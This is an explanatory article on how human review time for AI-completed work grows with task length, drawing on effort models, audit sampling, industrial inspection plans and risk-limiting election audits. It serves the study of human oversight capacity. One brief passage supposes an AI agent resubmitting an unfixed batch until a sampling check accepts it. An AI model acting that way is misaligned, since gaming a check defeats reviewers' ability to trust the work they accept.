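# How review time grows with the length of AI-completed work: slower than, in proportion to, or faster than the task

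## What it means for review time to grow slower or faster than the task

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, analyse data and draft reports, and a person often checks the result before anyone relies on it. Longer work takes longer to check, but researchers and users disagree about how much longer. If checking time grows more slowly than the work, one reviewer can take responsibility for larger and larger projects. If it grows faster, then beyond some project size a person might as well do the job by hand.

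This question now matters in practice because AI agents, which carry out a task by taking many actions on their own, now finish work that takes skilled people hours. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how agents perform inside the company, the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight.

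### The quantities and the formula

*Review time*, written R, is the working time a person spends checking a finished piece of work. It excludes time the work spends waiting in a queue. It also excludes other work people do for an AI system, such as specifying the task, correcting errors and dividing the job into pieces an agent can handle. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a mathematical model of the human effort that AI-assisted work needs, separates these activities from checking.

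*Task length*, written L, is the size of the task, measured by default in the hours a skilled person would need to do it unaided. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses the same unit in its ongoing measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's own running time would be a poor substitute, since agents typically work several times faster than experts on the tasks they complete.

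A simple formula connects the two:

R = a + b·L^β

The term a is the *start-up time*, which a reviewer spends reading the brief, finding a way around the files and learning what counts as acceptable before checking the first step. The coefficient b sets how long checking takes in general, and the *exponent* β sets how checking time grows with length. Growth is sublinear when β is below 1, linear when β equals 1 and superlinear when β is above 1.

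It is easy to confuse b with β. A better tool for reading code might halve b without changing β, which would halve the part of each review's time that depends on length. Liang argues that more capable agents similarly lower the coefficient on human effort but leave the exponent at 1. However, that conclusion follows from the assumptions of Liang's model, and Liang supports it with simulations of the model, not with timed reviews.

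The *review ratio*, R/L, is review time as a share of the time the task would take. If review has no start-up time, the ratio equals b·L^(β−1), so as tasks get longer it falls under sublinear growth in review time, stays constant under linear growth, and rises under superlinear growth.

### A 4-hour task, a 16-hour task and a 160-hour task

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check a 4-hour task, and that the start-up time is zero for now. A 16-hour task is four times as long, so its review takes 4^β times as long, which is 1, 2 or 4 hours for exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work, is 40 times as long as the 4-hour task. The table gives the review times, with the review ratio in brackets.

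| Exponent | 4-hour task | 16-hour task | 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 minutes (12.5%) | 60 minutes (6.25%) | 3.2 hours (2%) |
| 1 | 30 minutes (12.5%) | 120 minutes (12.5%) | 20 hours (12.5%) |
| 1.5 | 30 minutes (12.5%) | 240 minutes (25%) | 126 hours (79%) |

For a 16-hour task, the choice of exponent changes review time by one to three hours. For a 160-hour task, the difference is much larger. With an exponent of 0.5, a reviewer working 40 hours a week could check twelve of these month-long projects in a week. With an exponent of 1, the same reviewer could check two, and with 1.5, a single project would take more than three weeks.

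With the exponent of 1.5, the review ratio reaches 100% at 256 hours. Review time probably cannot keep growing this fast for much longer tasks, because a reviewer can always redo the task and compare the two results, which takes roughly L. Superlinear growth therefore probably holds only over some range of lengths, until review takes about as long as redoing the task.

The 160-hour case is realistic but goes beyond ordinary use. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 software projects for AI agents, contains tasks that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark-based estimates that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours with records from inside two AI companies. By his reading, those records show agents reaching 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes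 at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. Much of the dispute over the exponent therefore concerns work of a length that few people have yet had to review.

### Local elasticity

Including the start-up cost makes the exponent harder to estimate. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes getting oriented and then 2.5 minutes for every hour of task length, so that review time after the start-up grows linearly (β = 1). The 4-hour task takes 30 minutes to check and the 16-hour task takes 60, the same figures as in the table for an exponent of 0.5. Someone who had timed only those two reviews could not tell whether review time grew linearly after a start-up cost or with the square root of task length. For a 160-hour task, the review would take 7 hours in the first case and 3.2 hours in the second.

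For this reason it helps to have a second measure of growth that refers to one length at a time. The *local elasticity* is the percentage rise in review time for a 1% rise in task length, at a given length. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes it is the slope of the curve at that point. For the formula above it works out as

local elasticity = β·(1 − a/R)

If review has no start-up time, the elasticity equals β at every task length. Otherwise it starts below β and rises toward β as the start-up time becomes a smaller share of the review. In the 20-minute example, it is 0.33 for a 4-hour task, 0.67 for a 16-hour task and 0.95 for a 160-hour task.

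The usual way to estimate an exponent is to regress the logarithm of human effort on the logarithm of task size, as Liang does for simulated tasks. Applied to real reviews of short tasks, this method would estimate an average of local elasticities, and start-up time would lower the estimate. An elasticity of 0.5 among two-hour tasks is a good guide to review time for three-hour tasks, but it is unreliable for month-long projects.

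### The same chance of catching an error

Review times are comparable only if the reviews are equally good. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, gives an example of two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings, that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The six-minute time is accurate, but that review gave no protection against the wrong figures, so it would be odd to plot it on the same curve as the 34-minute review.

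A *fixed standard* means that the detection rate, the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds, stays the same as the task length L grows. R in the formula is the review time needed to meet that standard.

Lijo's model of checking shows how the standard and the clock fit together. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. To reach a 95% chance, the reviewer has to search for about 3κ minutes. Lijo's formula has no term for task length, but one can let κ depend on it. At a fixed detection rate R is then a fixed multiple of κ, and the exponent of review time is the exponent with which κ grows. In this model the whole dispute comes down to how much harder an error is to find when there is more work around it.

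Suppose the reviewer spends 30 minutes on every piece of work, whatever its length. Let κ be 10 minutes for the 4-hour task, so that 30 minutes gives the 95% chance, and let κ grow in proportion to length. For the 16-hour task, κ is 40 minutes and the chance of catching the error drops to 53%. For the 160-hour task, κ is 400 minutes and the chance is 7%. Even if κ grew only with the square root of length, the chance for the 160-hour task would be 38%. The exact percentages depend on the assumed search curve, which real reviewers may not follow. An analyst who had only the review times would see 30 minutes for all three tasks and report an exponent of zero.

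The time a review needs can differ from the time a reviewer spends, and a log of working hours records only the time spent. Reviewers choose how much to check, and they may spend less time than needed when they run out of patience, have a deadline or trust the AI system more than its record warrants. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy with highly capable AI in which human capacity to audit work becomes a tighter constraint as agents take on longer tasks. In that model, the pressure to automate continues even when auditors cannot keep up, and firms have a commercial incentive to use unverified work. If that is right, the gap between time needed and time spent should widen as tasks get longer, and records of actual reviewing would make the time needed appear to grow more slowly than it does.

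A fixed budget also weakens checking within a single review. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person checking the claims of a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind most current agents) over several rounds. When the person divides a fixed amount of effort equally among the rounds, each added round leaves less effort for each check, so each check catches less. In the paper's calculation, increasing the budget ninefold, from 20 units to 180, extended the longest review that still met its guarantee only from four rounds to ten. This result gives no value of β because rounds measure the length of the review, not the task, but it shows how quickly holding the standard constant can use up extra effort.

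"The same standard" can mean catching each error with the same probability or, more strictly, having the same chance of catching every error in the work. If errors occur at a constant rate per hour of task, and the 4-hour task contains one, the 160-hour task contains forty. A reviewer with a 95% chance of catching each error will miss two on average, and will catch all forty only about 13% of the time. Under Lijo's search curve, and with independent errors, restoring a 95% chance of catching them all would take about 6.7κ minutes instead of 3κ, which more than doubles the review time on top of any growth in κ itself. The detection rate per error is more convenient for comparing lengths, but review time will grow more steeply than the table suggests for somebody who cannot tolerate a single mistake.

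### The rival models

In the simplest model, the reviewer spends a fixed time getting started and then a constant *per-step time*, the time it takes to inspect one unit of the work on its own, so review time becomes nearly proportional to length as the work gets longer. Liang's model is of this kind, since it assumes that verification takes at least a fixed amount of effort per decision in the task. In a sampling model, the reviewer checks a random sample, whose size depends far more on the *tolerable error rate* (the share of faulty items the reviewer will accept in work that passes) than on the amount of work. Lijo calculates that about 300 audits that find no faults support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of an AI system's drafts are faulty, whether it goes on to produce ten thousand drafts or a million. In a proof model, the work comes with evidence that is much quicker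 to check than the work was to produce, and Liang accepts that formal proofs or automated tests could keep verification effort constant.

The model that predicts superlinear growth assumes that reviewers must *re-derive* a result, reconstructing the reasoning behind it, because reading the result does not show whether it is right. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research that AI agents carry out under a person's direction, says that the researcher must be able to reproduce the reasoning behind every major claim. If that reasoning has many interacting steps, the reviewer also has to check the links between them, and the number of links can grow faster than the number of steps. A researcher at METR (2026) expects a similar pattern in failures, with an AI system that needs half as many human interventions probably failing in more complex ways, so that each intervention takes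 more labour. This is an informed guess without measurements, and it concerns repairing work as much as checking it.

These models differ first on *dependency*, where judging one step requires knowing something about another. Sampling works well on a thousand separate invoices but badly on a chain of argument in which the fortieth step fails because of an assumption in the third. The models also differ on how serious a missed error is, since a reviewer who can tolerate a few faulty items may sample, while one who can't has to look at everything. The third difference is whether the work includes any evidence that it is correct.

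The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to measure length in pages or hours. A month of mathematics may produce two pages, while a day of routine programming may produce thousands of lines. If output grows with the square root of the hours worked and a reviewer spends the same time on each page, review time grows in proportion to pages (an exponent of 1) but with the square root of hours (an exponent of 0.5).

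## The case for proportional growth: a start-up cost plus a constant cost per step

People who expect review time to grow in proportion to the work argue that a reviewer can't know whether a step is right without looking at it, so an agent that takes twice as many steps leaves twice as much to look at. If every step takes about the same time to inspect, the exponent is exactly 1 and review time follows R = a + b·L, where a is the start-up time and b is the time per step. Liang says people who write software with AI commonly find that the agent makes them faster, but that a task twice as long still takes roughly twice the human effort.

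Proportional growth also fits Lijo's search curve, in which κ is the average time to find an error. Lijo derives the curve for someone who searches at a steady rate without knowing where the error might be. If the work is twice as long, that person has twice as much to search, so κ doubles.

### How a straight line comes to look curved

Suppose the start-up cost is 30 minutes and inspection takes 6 minutes per hour of task length.

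| Task length | Review time | Review ratio | Local elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36 minutes | 60% | 0.17 |
| 10 hours | 90 minutes | 15% | 0.67 |
| 100 hours | 630 minutes | 10.5% | 0.95 |

The exponent estimated from the shorter reviews is too low, as it was with the 20-minute start-up time in the earlier example. Here, the 1-hour and 10-hour tasks give an exponent of about 0.4.

The ratio a/b, which is 5 hours in this example, determines how misleading short tasks are. A 5-hour task takes as long to get into as to inspect, so its elasticity is 0.5. The elasticity reaches 0.9 only at 45 hours, nine times that length. Distinguishing a straight line with a start-up cost from true sublinear growth therefore requires reviews of tasks much longer than a/b, or a separate measurement of the start-up cost.

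Better tools and agents make this harder. If the inspection time halves to 3 minutes per task-hour while the start-up cost stays at 30 minutes, a/b doubles to 10 hours and the elasticity of review time for a 10-hour task falls from 0.67 to 0.5. Reviews would seem to scale better every year, even though the exponent stayed at 1.

Because of the start-up cost, total review time also depends on how the work is divided. At these rates, one 100-hour project takes 630 minutes to review, while ten unrelated 10-hour tasks take 900 minutes and a hundred unrelated 1-hour tasks take 3,600. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are expensive, defines supervisory load as the number of outputs times the reviewer time per output. For a given review time per output, load is therefore proportional to the number of outputs by definition. If an organisation submits 50%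 more outputs in a year and each takes 20% longer to review, its load rises by 80%, but only the 20% increase could be evidence about the exponent.

### Liang's four kinds of effort

Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* (March 2026) gives the most detailed argument for proportional growth. Liang treats a task as a sequence of E decisions and splits human effort, H, into specification, verification, correction and decomposition (dividing the task into pieces).

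Specification depends on novelty. Liang calls a decision novel when the agent cannot predict what the person wants, and writes ν for the share of such decisions. The person has to supply the answer to each of them, which takes effort ν·E. For verification, Liang reasons that the output grows with E and that any meaningful check must inspect at least a fraction of it, so the effort is at least c_v·E, where c_v depends on how far the person trusts the agent. Correction is proportional because small errors accumulate and the person has to step in at regular intervals. Liang enters decomposition as a constant cost per decision without a separate derivation. The sum is

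H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E

and Liang says openly that adding up four proportional terms is essentially bookkeeping.

Only the verification term is review time, and the argument for it gives only a lower bound, c_v·E. This rules out growth slower than the task but not faster growth. The inequality becomes an equality only when Liang adds up the four terms. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and learn from the ones they accept, also treats proportional growth as the lowest case. Its illustrative formula sets the cost of checking a candidate at a constant times the candidate's length to the power β, with β at least 1. It has no start-up term, and β is an assumption there too.

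Liang grants that a perfectly trusted agent would bring c_v down to zero, which would remove the floor, but argues that learning how far to trust an agent takes experience in proportion to E. This argument is weaker for later tasks, because experience carries over between similar ones. A person who has checked an agent's bookkeeping for a year does not have to learn from scratch how far to trust it on the next, longer set of accounts.

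From the sum, Liang concludes that there is no middle ground. Either all four coefficients are zero and human effort is constant, or at least one is positive and effort grows in proportion to the task. The conclusion does follow, but it concerns very long tasks. In one of the calculations meant to illustrate it, Liang lets routine decisions cost an amount that grows only with the logarithm of E:

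H = ν·E + (1 − ν)·2·log₂E + 0.05·E

With 1% novelty, effort rises from about 19 units at 100 decisions to about 80 at 1,000, an apparent exponent of 0.62. Between 10,000 and 100,000 decisions, the apparent exponent is 0.98. The proportional terms eventually dominate, as Liang says, but a person whose tasks involve a few hundred decisions would see sublinear growth and could plan for it.

### A check every 22 steps

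Liang also reaches proportional growth by counting how often a person has to step in, an argument that builds on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's idea of a "march of nines". Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A task of E steps then comes out entirely right with probability p^E. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 36.6% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 0.6% of the time. To keep the chance of success above a target T, the person has to check every

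k = ln T / ln p

steps, rounded down. With 99% reliability per step and a target of 80%, that is every 22 steps. With 95% reliability it is every 4. At the 22-step interval, a task of 1,000 steps needs about 45 checks and one of 10,000 steps about 450, so the number of checks grows in proportion to length.

Total review time grows in proportion to the length of the work only if each check takes the same time, however much work came before it. This is true when the reviewer can judge each set of 22 steps on its own, but not when those steps depend on earlier ones. If the reviewer also has to reorient themselves at each check, the start-up time recurs every 22 steps and becomes part of the review time per step.

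Liang introduces 80% reliability as a target for the whole task, but in the calculation the person steps in when the reliability of the stretch since the last check would fall below 80%. One stretch in five then contains an error, so the finished work is good only if the checks catch nearly all of these errors. Real checks miss some, and a longer task has more stretches in which to miss one. Under Lijo's search curve, keeping the whole task at 80% requires about 3.7κ minutes per check for 1,000 steps and 6.0κ for 10,000, where κ is the average time to find an error within one stretch. A task ten times as long then takes about 16 times as much checking, an exponent of roughly 1.2 over that range. So the argument for proportional growth gives somewhat faster growth when the 80% target applies to the whole task.

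Each additional nine of per-step reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, say) cuts the number of checks tenfold, and at 99.9% the interval between checks is 223 steps. Liang says that better agents help only a little here, since each nine takes about as much engineering effort as the one before. But a tenfold cut for the same effort each time is a large gain. For any given agent, the number of checks still grows in proportion to the task. If people hand over longer tasks only as agents become more reliable, though, the number of checks per task could stay about the same from year to year.

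### Why the simulated exponents are no evidence

Liang simulated the model for tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 trials at each of nine sizes. The estimated exponents of human effort for four kinds of agent and task were 0.999, 1.004, 1.002 and 1.004. More accurate agents that could correct themselves needed less human effort per decision, but their exponent was also about 1.

The simulated effort had to grow in proportion to the number of decisions because the program adds fixed amounts of effort per decision: one unit for each novel decision, two units for each error that the agent does not catch, and 0.05 or 0.02 units per decision for verification. Liang says that the simulations do not "prove" the model, and describes them as a way to confirm that the consequences follow from the assumptions.

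They are even less informative about review time. In the setting with 30% novelty, verification takes 0.05 of the 0.84 units of human effort per decision, or about 6%. If Liang had made verification a constant, or left it out, the estimated exponent would still have been close to 1, because specification and correction make up most of the total.

The outside evidence Liang cites also leaves the exponent open. It includes METR's trial, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on 246 tasks when they could use AI tools, and a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals that linked more AI use to slightly lower delivery throughput. These results bear on how large the human effort is, but none of the figures Liang takes from them shows how that effort changes as tasks get longer. Liang also mentions that the paper itself, written with an AI model, took human effort in proportion to its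 complexity, but a single paper can't show how effort changes with length. Near the end, Liang grants that the exponent is something "our model assumes more than derives".

### When the assumptions fail

The case for proportional growth is only as good as the assumptions it rests on. Liang lists five and, for each, says what happens to human effort if it is false.

| Assumption | If it is false, according to Liang |
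|---|---|
| A1: decisions are independent, and each adds a fixed amount to what the person must specify | One high-level instruction can settle many decisions, and effort might grow as E^(1−ε), slightly slower than the task |
| A2: every decision is either novel or routine, and a constant share is novel | The sharp boundary softens, but effort stays proportional |
| A3: checking requires inspecting the output | Tests or formal proofs could make verification effort constant |
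| A4: the person knows in advance what they want | If wishes form during the work, effort is at least proportional; an agent with goals of its own falls outside the model |
| A5: the agent does not learn during the task | If novelty falls as 1/t, where t counts the decisions so far, specification grows only with the logarithm of E |

Liang's concession on A1 contradicts the claim that there is no middle ground, a claim Liang calls "the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong". Liang puts no number on ε. If it were 0.2, a tenfold longer task would take 6.3 times the effort. Reviewers can benefit from the same structure. When an agent has applied one currency conversion in five hundred cells of a spreadsheet, the reviewer can do most of the review by checking the rule and confirming that it covers every cell. But Liang considers only links that save effort. Decisions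 can also depend on each other in ways that require the reviewer to compare them, which raises the exponent.

A3 matters most for review. Liang measures *verifiability*, the degree to which a machine can check the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, and assumes that the effort of human checking falls linearly as verifiability rises. If automated tests settle 90% of decisions, a person still has to read the remaining 10%, and review time stays proportional to task length with a tenth of the slope. If tests settle every decision, the proportional term disappears. Liang maintains that total human effort would still be proportional, because knowing whether an output is correct does not tell anyone what the correct output is. But that argument concerns specification, which review time excludes, so it does not restore the proportional term for review. Someone still has to write the tests, and Liang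 recommends doing so before handing over the task. If the number of tests grows with the task, part of the proportional effort moves from after the work to before it.

The bound also assumes that the reviewer inspects a fixed *fraction* of the output. It doesn't apply to a reviewer who samples a fixed number of items regardless of how many there are, even if they use no proof or test.

Liang thinks that if the framework is wrong, the most likely reason is that A5 fails. If an agent learned so quickly that the chance of a novel decision fell as 1/t, a person would have to specify about 5 decisions in a task of 100 and about 7.5 in a task of 1,000. In March 2026, Liang believed that no system learned this quickly, because during a task agents update the text they are working from but not their underlying abilities.

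Liang leaves out the reviewer's learning. Somebody who has read two hundred pages of one agent's work knows its habits and usual mistakes, and may read the next two hundred faster. If the average time per step fell by 10% with each doubling of length, total review time would grow as length to the power 0.85. Fatigue works in the opposite direction, and the net effect has to be measured. Constant time per step is a reasonable starting point, but there is no strong reason to expect it to hold exactly.

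### What the start-up cost depends on

So far *a* has been a constant. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) also uses a constant, in its model of a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among many projects. The worker spends a fixed time t₀ setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then chooses how long to review and correct the result. One unit of time is the amount of review that has a 63% chance of fixing a failed attempt.

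A longer set-up makes more review worthwhile, because a failed project wastes the set-up time. In Qi and Wang's solution, the worker stops reviewing altogether once the AI's success rate reaches t₀/(1 + t₀), where t₀ is the set-up time. This threshold is 50% when set-up takes one unit of time and 80% when it takes four. The result is purely mathematical and describes how much time a worker would choose to spend. The model has no variable for task length, so the result has no bearing on the exponent. As in the model, the same person often does both the set-up and the review. A worker who wrote the brief and found the files already knows part of what a reviewer needs to learn, whereas a colleague who comes in at the end has to learn it during the review.

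There is some evidence that the start-up cost also depends on what surrounds the work. In software, developers usually propose changes to a large existing body of code, the repository, as a *pull request* that others comment on before accepting it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on pull requests written by AI agents in 2,034 public repositories. A program extracted the names of files and functions from each comment and looked them up in the repository as it stood before the change. It counted a comment if a name matched something there that the pull request had not touched. For example, the comment "Use rootedParentOf util function" referred to a function in a file outside the change.

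About 6.5% of the comments pointed outside the change in this way. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1% of comments matched, so coincidence explains little of the 6.5%. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). This fits the idea that a reviewer has to know the code around a change as well as the change itself, and that a larger project has more to know. If so, a in the formula would rise with the amount of surrounding code even when L stays the same.

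The support is indirect, since Farrag counted comments and did not measure review time. Larger repositories also contain more functions to mention, and Farrag considers this explanation at least as consistent with the data. Project members were no more likely than outsiders to name code outside the change, which is odd if the comments reflect knowledge of the project. The program found only about 59% of the true references on agents' pull requests. When Farrag corrected for its errors in a simpler model, the odds ratio was 1.22, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.69, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

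The rise also seems to come from the smaller repositories. The odds ratio was 1.67 below 1,500 code files and 0.97, with a wide interval, above that size. Farrag chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Pull requests without signs of AI authorship showed a similar rise, so the pattern does not seem specific to agents. The study compares different repositories rather than following any of them as it grows.

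Even a modest effect of this kind could distort an estimate of the exponent. Suppose that each additional hour of work adds 6 minutes of review, as in the earlier example, but the start-up cost is 30 minutes in a small repository and 60 in a large one. If the 1-hour tasks come from small repositories and the 10-hour tasks from large ones, the reviews take 36 and 120 minutes and the apparent exponent is 0.52. If the 1-hour tasks come from large repositories and the 10-hour tasks from small ones, the reviews take 66 and 90 minutes and the apparent exponent is 0.13.

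## The case for slower growth by sampling: what audit statistics allow

Unlike the reviewer in Liang's model, auditors, factory inspectors and election officials often inspect a fixed number of items, however many there are in total, and use statistics to work out what they can conclude from the sample. For some kinds of AI-made work, those statistics support an exponent close to zero, provided the reviewer can accept a certain rate of errors. If even a handful of errors would be too many, the sample has to grow with the work, and the exponent goes back to 1.

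### Why 59 items can be enough

Suppose an agent has entered 10,000 invoices into a company's accounts. The reviewer first defines the *population*, the set of items the verdict will cover, and decides what counts as a faulty item. The reviewer then chooses a tolerable error rate, say 5%, and a confidence level, say 95%, and picks invoices at random, each with the same chance of selection.

The sample has to be large enough that a bad set of invoices would rarely look clean. If 5% of the invoices are faulty, one picked at random is correct with probability 0.95, and n of them are all correct with probability 0.95^n. The reviewer wants this probability to be at most 5%. For a tolerable error rate p, that takes

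n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

items, rounded up. This is 59 items for a tolerable rate of 5% and 299 for 1%, which matches Lijo's figure of about 300 clean audits. For small p it is close to 3/p. If all 59 invoices turn out to be correct, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the whole set are faulty.

The formula has no term for the number of invoices because it assumes an unlimited population. In a small population, the reviewer needs fewer checks, since each correct invoice removed raises the share of faulty ones among the rest. If exactly 5% are faulty, the reviewer must check 45 invoices from a population of 100, 57 from 1,000, and 59 from either 10,000 or a million.

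At three minutes an invoice, checking the sample takes about three hours for both the batch of 10,000 invoices and the batch of a million. If a clerk would need six minutes to enter an invoice by hand, the two batches represent 1,000 and 100,000 hours of work, so review time falls from 0.3% of the work time to 0.003%.

Auditors routinely work this way. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, gives an example with the same figures. An auditor who tolerates a 5% deviation rate and finds no deviations among 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high. According to the standard, the number of items in the population has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very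 small.

A sample this small can show that the error rate is within the tolerable 5% only if it contains no faults. According to McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the American accounting profession's audit guide, a sample of 60 with no faults means that the true rate is probably no higher than 4.9%. One fault raises that limit to 7.7%, and two raise it to 10.2%. Even if the agent's real error rate is only 1%, a sample of 59 contains at least one fault about 45% of the time.

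### What a failed sample costs

Dodge and Romig, two engineers in the Bell telephone system, dealt with this problem in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they set out an economical way to accept or reject whole lots of a manufactured product, and in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) they published tables for doing so. The inspector checks n pieces and accepts the lot if no more than c are defective. Otherwise the inspector checks every remaining piece and corrects the bad ones.

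Their worked example is a lot of 1,000 pieces from a factory where usually 0.45% of pieces are defective. The buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot in which 3% are defective. Several combinations of sample size n and allowed number of defects c give that protection, but they require very different amounts of inspection.

| Sample size | Defects the plan accepts | Chance of having to inspect the rest | Average number of pieces inspected |
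|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 290 | 5 | 0.2% | 291 |

The plan with the smallest sample requires the most inspection here, because more than a quarter of ordinary lots fail it. The plan that requires the least inspection also depends on the size of the lot, since a failed sample from a bigger lot leaves more pieces to inspect. Reworking the example for 10,000 pieces gives a minimum average of roughly 340 inspections, compared with 205 for 1,000 pieces. A lot ten times as large takes about 1.7 times the inspection, so the exponent is about 0.2 when the inspection after failed samples is included.

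A reviewer of AI-made work might send a failed batch back to the agent instead of reading the rest, which takes little human time. But the 10% risk of accepting a batch at the tolerance limit applies to each submission, so an agent that submits such a batch seven times without fixing it has about an even chance of getting it accepted at least once.

Dodge and Romig also recommend sampling only for pieces that are similar, and preferably made in quantity under the same conditions. Sampling is not meant to ensure that each piece conforms, and it may be unsuitable for a property vital to the product's function.

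### Elections, where the margin sets the sample

Election officials apply the same idea to very large populations. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they examine randomly chosen paper ballots to test whether the reported winner won. If the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot by hand. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a set chance, often 95%, of correcting the result, and it never changes the result when the winner is right.

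The number of ballots election officials need to check in an audit depends mainly on the margin of victory. Stark (2023), in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, estimated the sample sizes for two real contests, assuming that the reported results were correct. California's 2020 presidential vote, with nearly 18 million voters and a margin of 28.7%, would have required about 72 ballots. Georgia's 2022 contest for secretary of state, with 3.9 million voters and a margin of 9.2%, would have required about 700. Georgia had less than a quarter of the voters but needed almost ten times the sample, because the sample size in this kind of audit is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the margin.

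By the same relationship, an audit of the Texas Senate race would need around 400 ballots. The winner led by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). The estimate assumes a 5% risk limit and the same method, in which officials read the chosen ballots without comparing each one to the machine's record of it.

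In Stark's example of 20,000 ballots and a 5% margin, officials need to check about 125 ballots if they can compare each one with the machine's reading of it, but about 2,300 if they have only the totals. An AI agent that supplies a source for every figure in a spreadsheet, rather than only the final sum, gives a reviewer something similar to those individual readings.

Officials can audit an election with a small sample of ballots because a single wrong ballot hardly matters. Errors matter only if there are enough to change the winner, so the margin serves as the tolerable error rate. Some AI-completed work is similar. If an agent has sorted 100,000 complaints and reports that 60% concern late delivery, a manager who only needs to know whether most complaints are about late delivery can check a sample of a few hundred.

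Laws do not always use statistics to set the size of an audit. Besides its risk-limiting audit, Pennsylvania requires every county to recount 2% of its ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). The recount therefore grows in proportion to the number of ballots up to 100,000, then stays at 2,000, regardless of the margin.

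### When the number of errors matters

Sampling has a low exponent because it drops the constant detection rate that the earlier formula for review time assumed. A reviewer who checks 59 of 10,000 invoices will find about 0.6% of the errors. If 500 invoices are faulty, the reviewer finds about three and learns that the batch is bad, but can't correct the other 497 without more checking to find them.

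Even the verdict becomes expensive when the reviewer cares about a fixed number of errors. Suppose a legal brief cites many cases and the agent has invented a few of them. If f of the citations are false and the reviewer checks a share x of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − x)^f. To have a 95% chance of hitting at least one, the reviewer must check a share of

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/f)

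To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false citation, a reviewer must sample about 45% of the citations if five are false, 78% if two are, and 95% if only one is. With five false citations, that means checking about 450 out of 1,000 or 4,500 out of 10,000. Review time still grows in proportion to length, but it is shorter than the time needed to read everything.

When the tolerance for errors falls between a fixed rate and a fixed number, the sample grows with an exponent between 0 and 1. If the number of errors the reviewer can accept grows as the number of items to the power γ, the sample grows approximately as the number of items to the power 1 − γ. A client who accepts 10 errors in 1,000 records and about 32 in 10,000 is using γ = 0.5, and the reviewer needs about 300 checks in the first case and 950 in the second. Two reviewers could therefore correctly estimate different exponents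 for the same work because their clients have different tolerances.

### The Predictive Value of Pass

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work through the fixed-number case for documents that AI systems write. They ask how much a reader should trust a document of n claims after a reviewer has checked b of them and found nothing wrong. In their model, a document is either reliable, with no false or unsupported claims, or unreliable, with f of them. Before the check, the reader gives it a probability p of being reliable. A reliable document always passes. An unreliable one passes if the sample happens to miss all its bad claims, which has probability

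q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims out of n. The *Predictive Value of Pass* (PVP) is the probability that a document which passed is reliable:

PVP = p / (p + (1 − p)·q)

If a document contains 40 claims, two of them false, a reviewer who checks five at random will miss both false claims 76% of the time. A reader who initially thought the document was equally likely to contain no false claims or two should therefore be only about 57% confident that it contains none after it passes this review.

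If f and b stay the same while n grows, each bad claim becomes a smaller part of the document and is easier to miss, so q rises and the PVP falls. Bańka and Chudziak prove that the PVP cannot rise with length under these conditions. Adding true claims to a document that contains false ones therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass less reliable.

They then calculate how many checks are needed to keep the PVP at a target. With p = 0.5 and two false claims, a PVP of at least 0.8 requires checking 5 of 10 claims, or 40 of 80. A PVP of at least 0.9 requires checking 7 of 10, or 53 of 80. In their model of the decision, a threshold of 0.8 is right for a reader who would lose four times as much by accepting an unreliable document as they would gain by accepting a reliable one.

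For long documents they give the approximation

b ≈ (n/f)·log(1/q₀)

where q₀ is the largest acceptable chance that an unreliable document passes. The required checking is then proportional to length. The approximation is accurate only when the sample is a small part of the document, and the sample a reviewer needs for one or two errors is not. For 80 claims and a PVP of 0.8 it gives 55 checks, where the exact answer is 40. Both versions grow in proportion to n, so the exponent is still 1, but the approximate slope is too steep.

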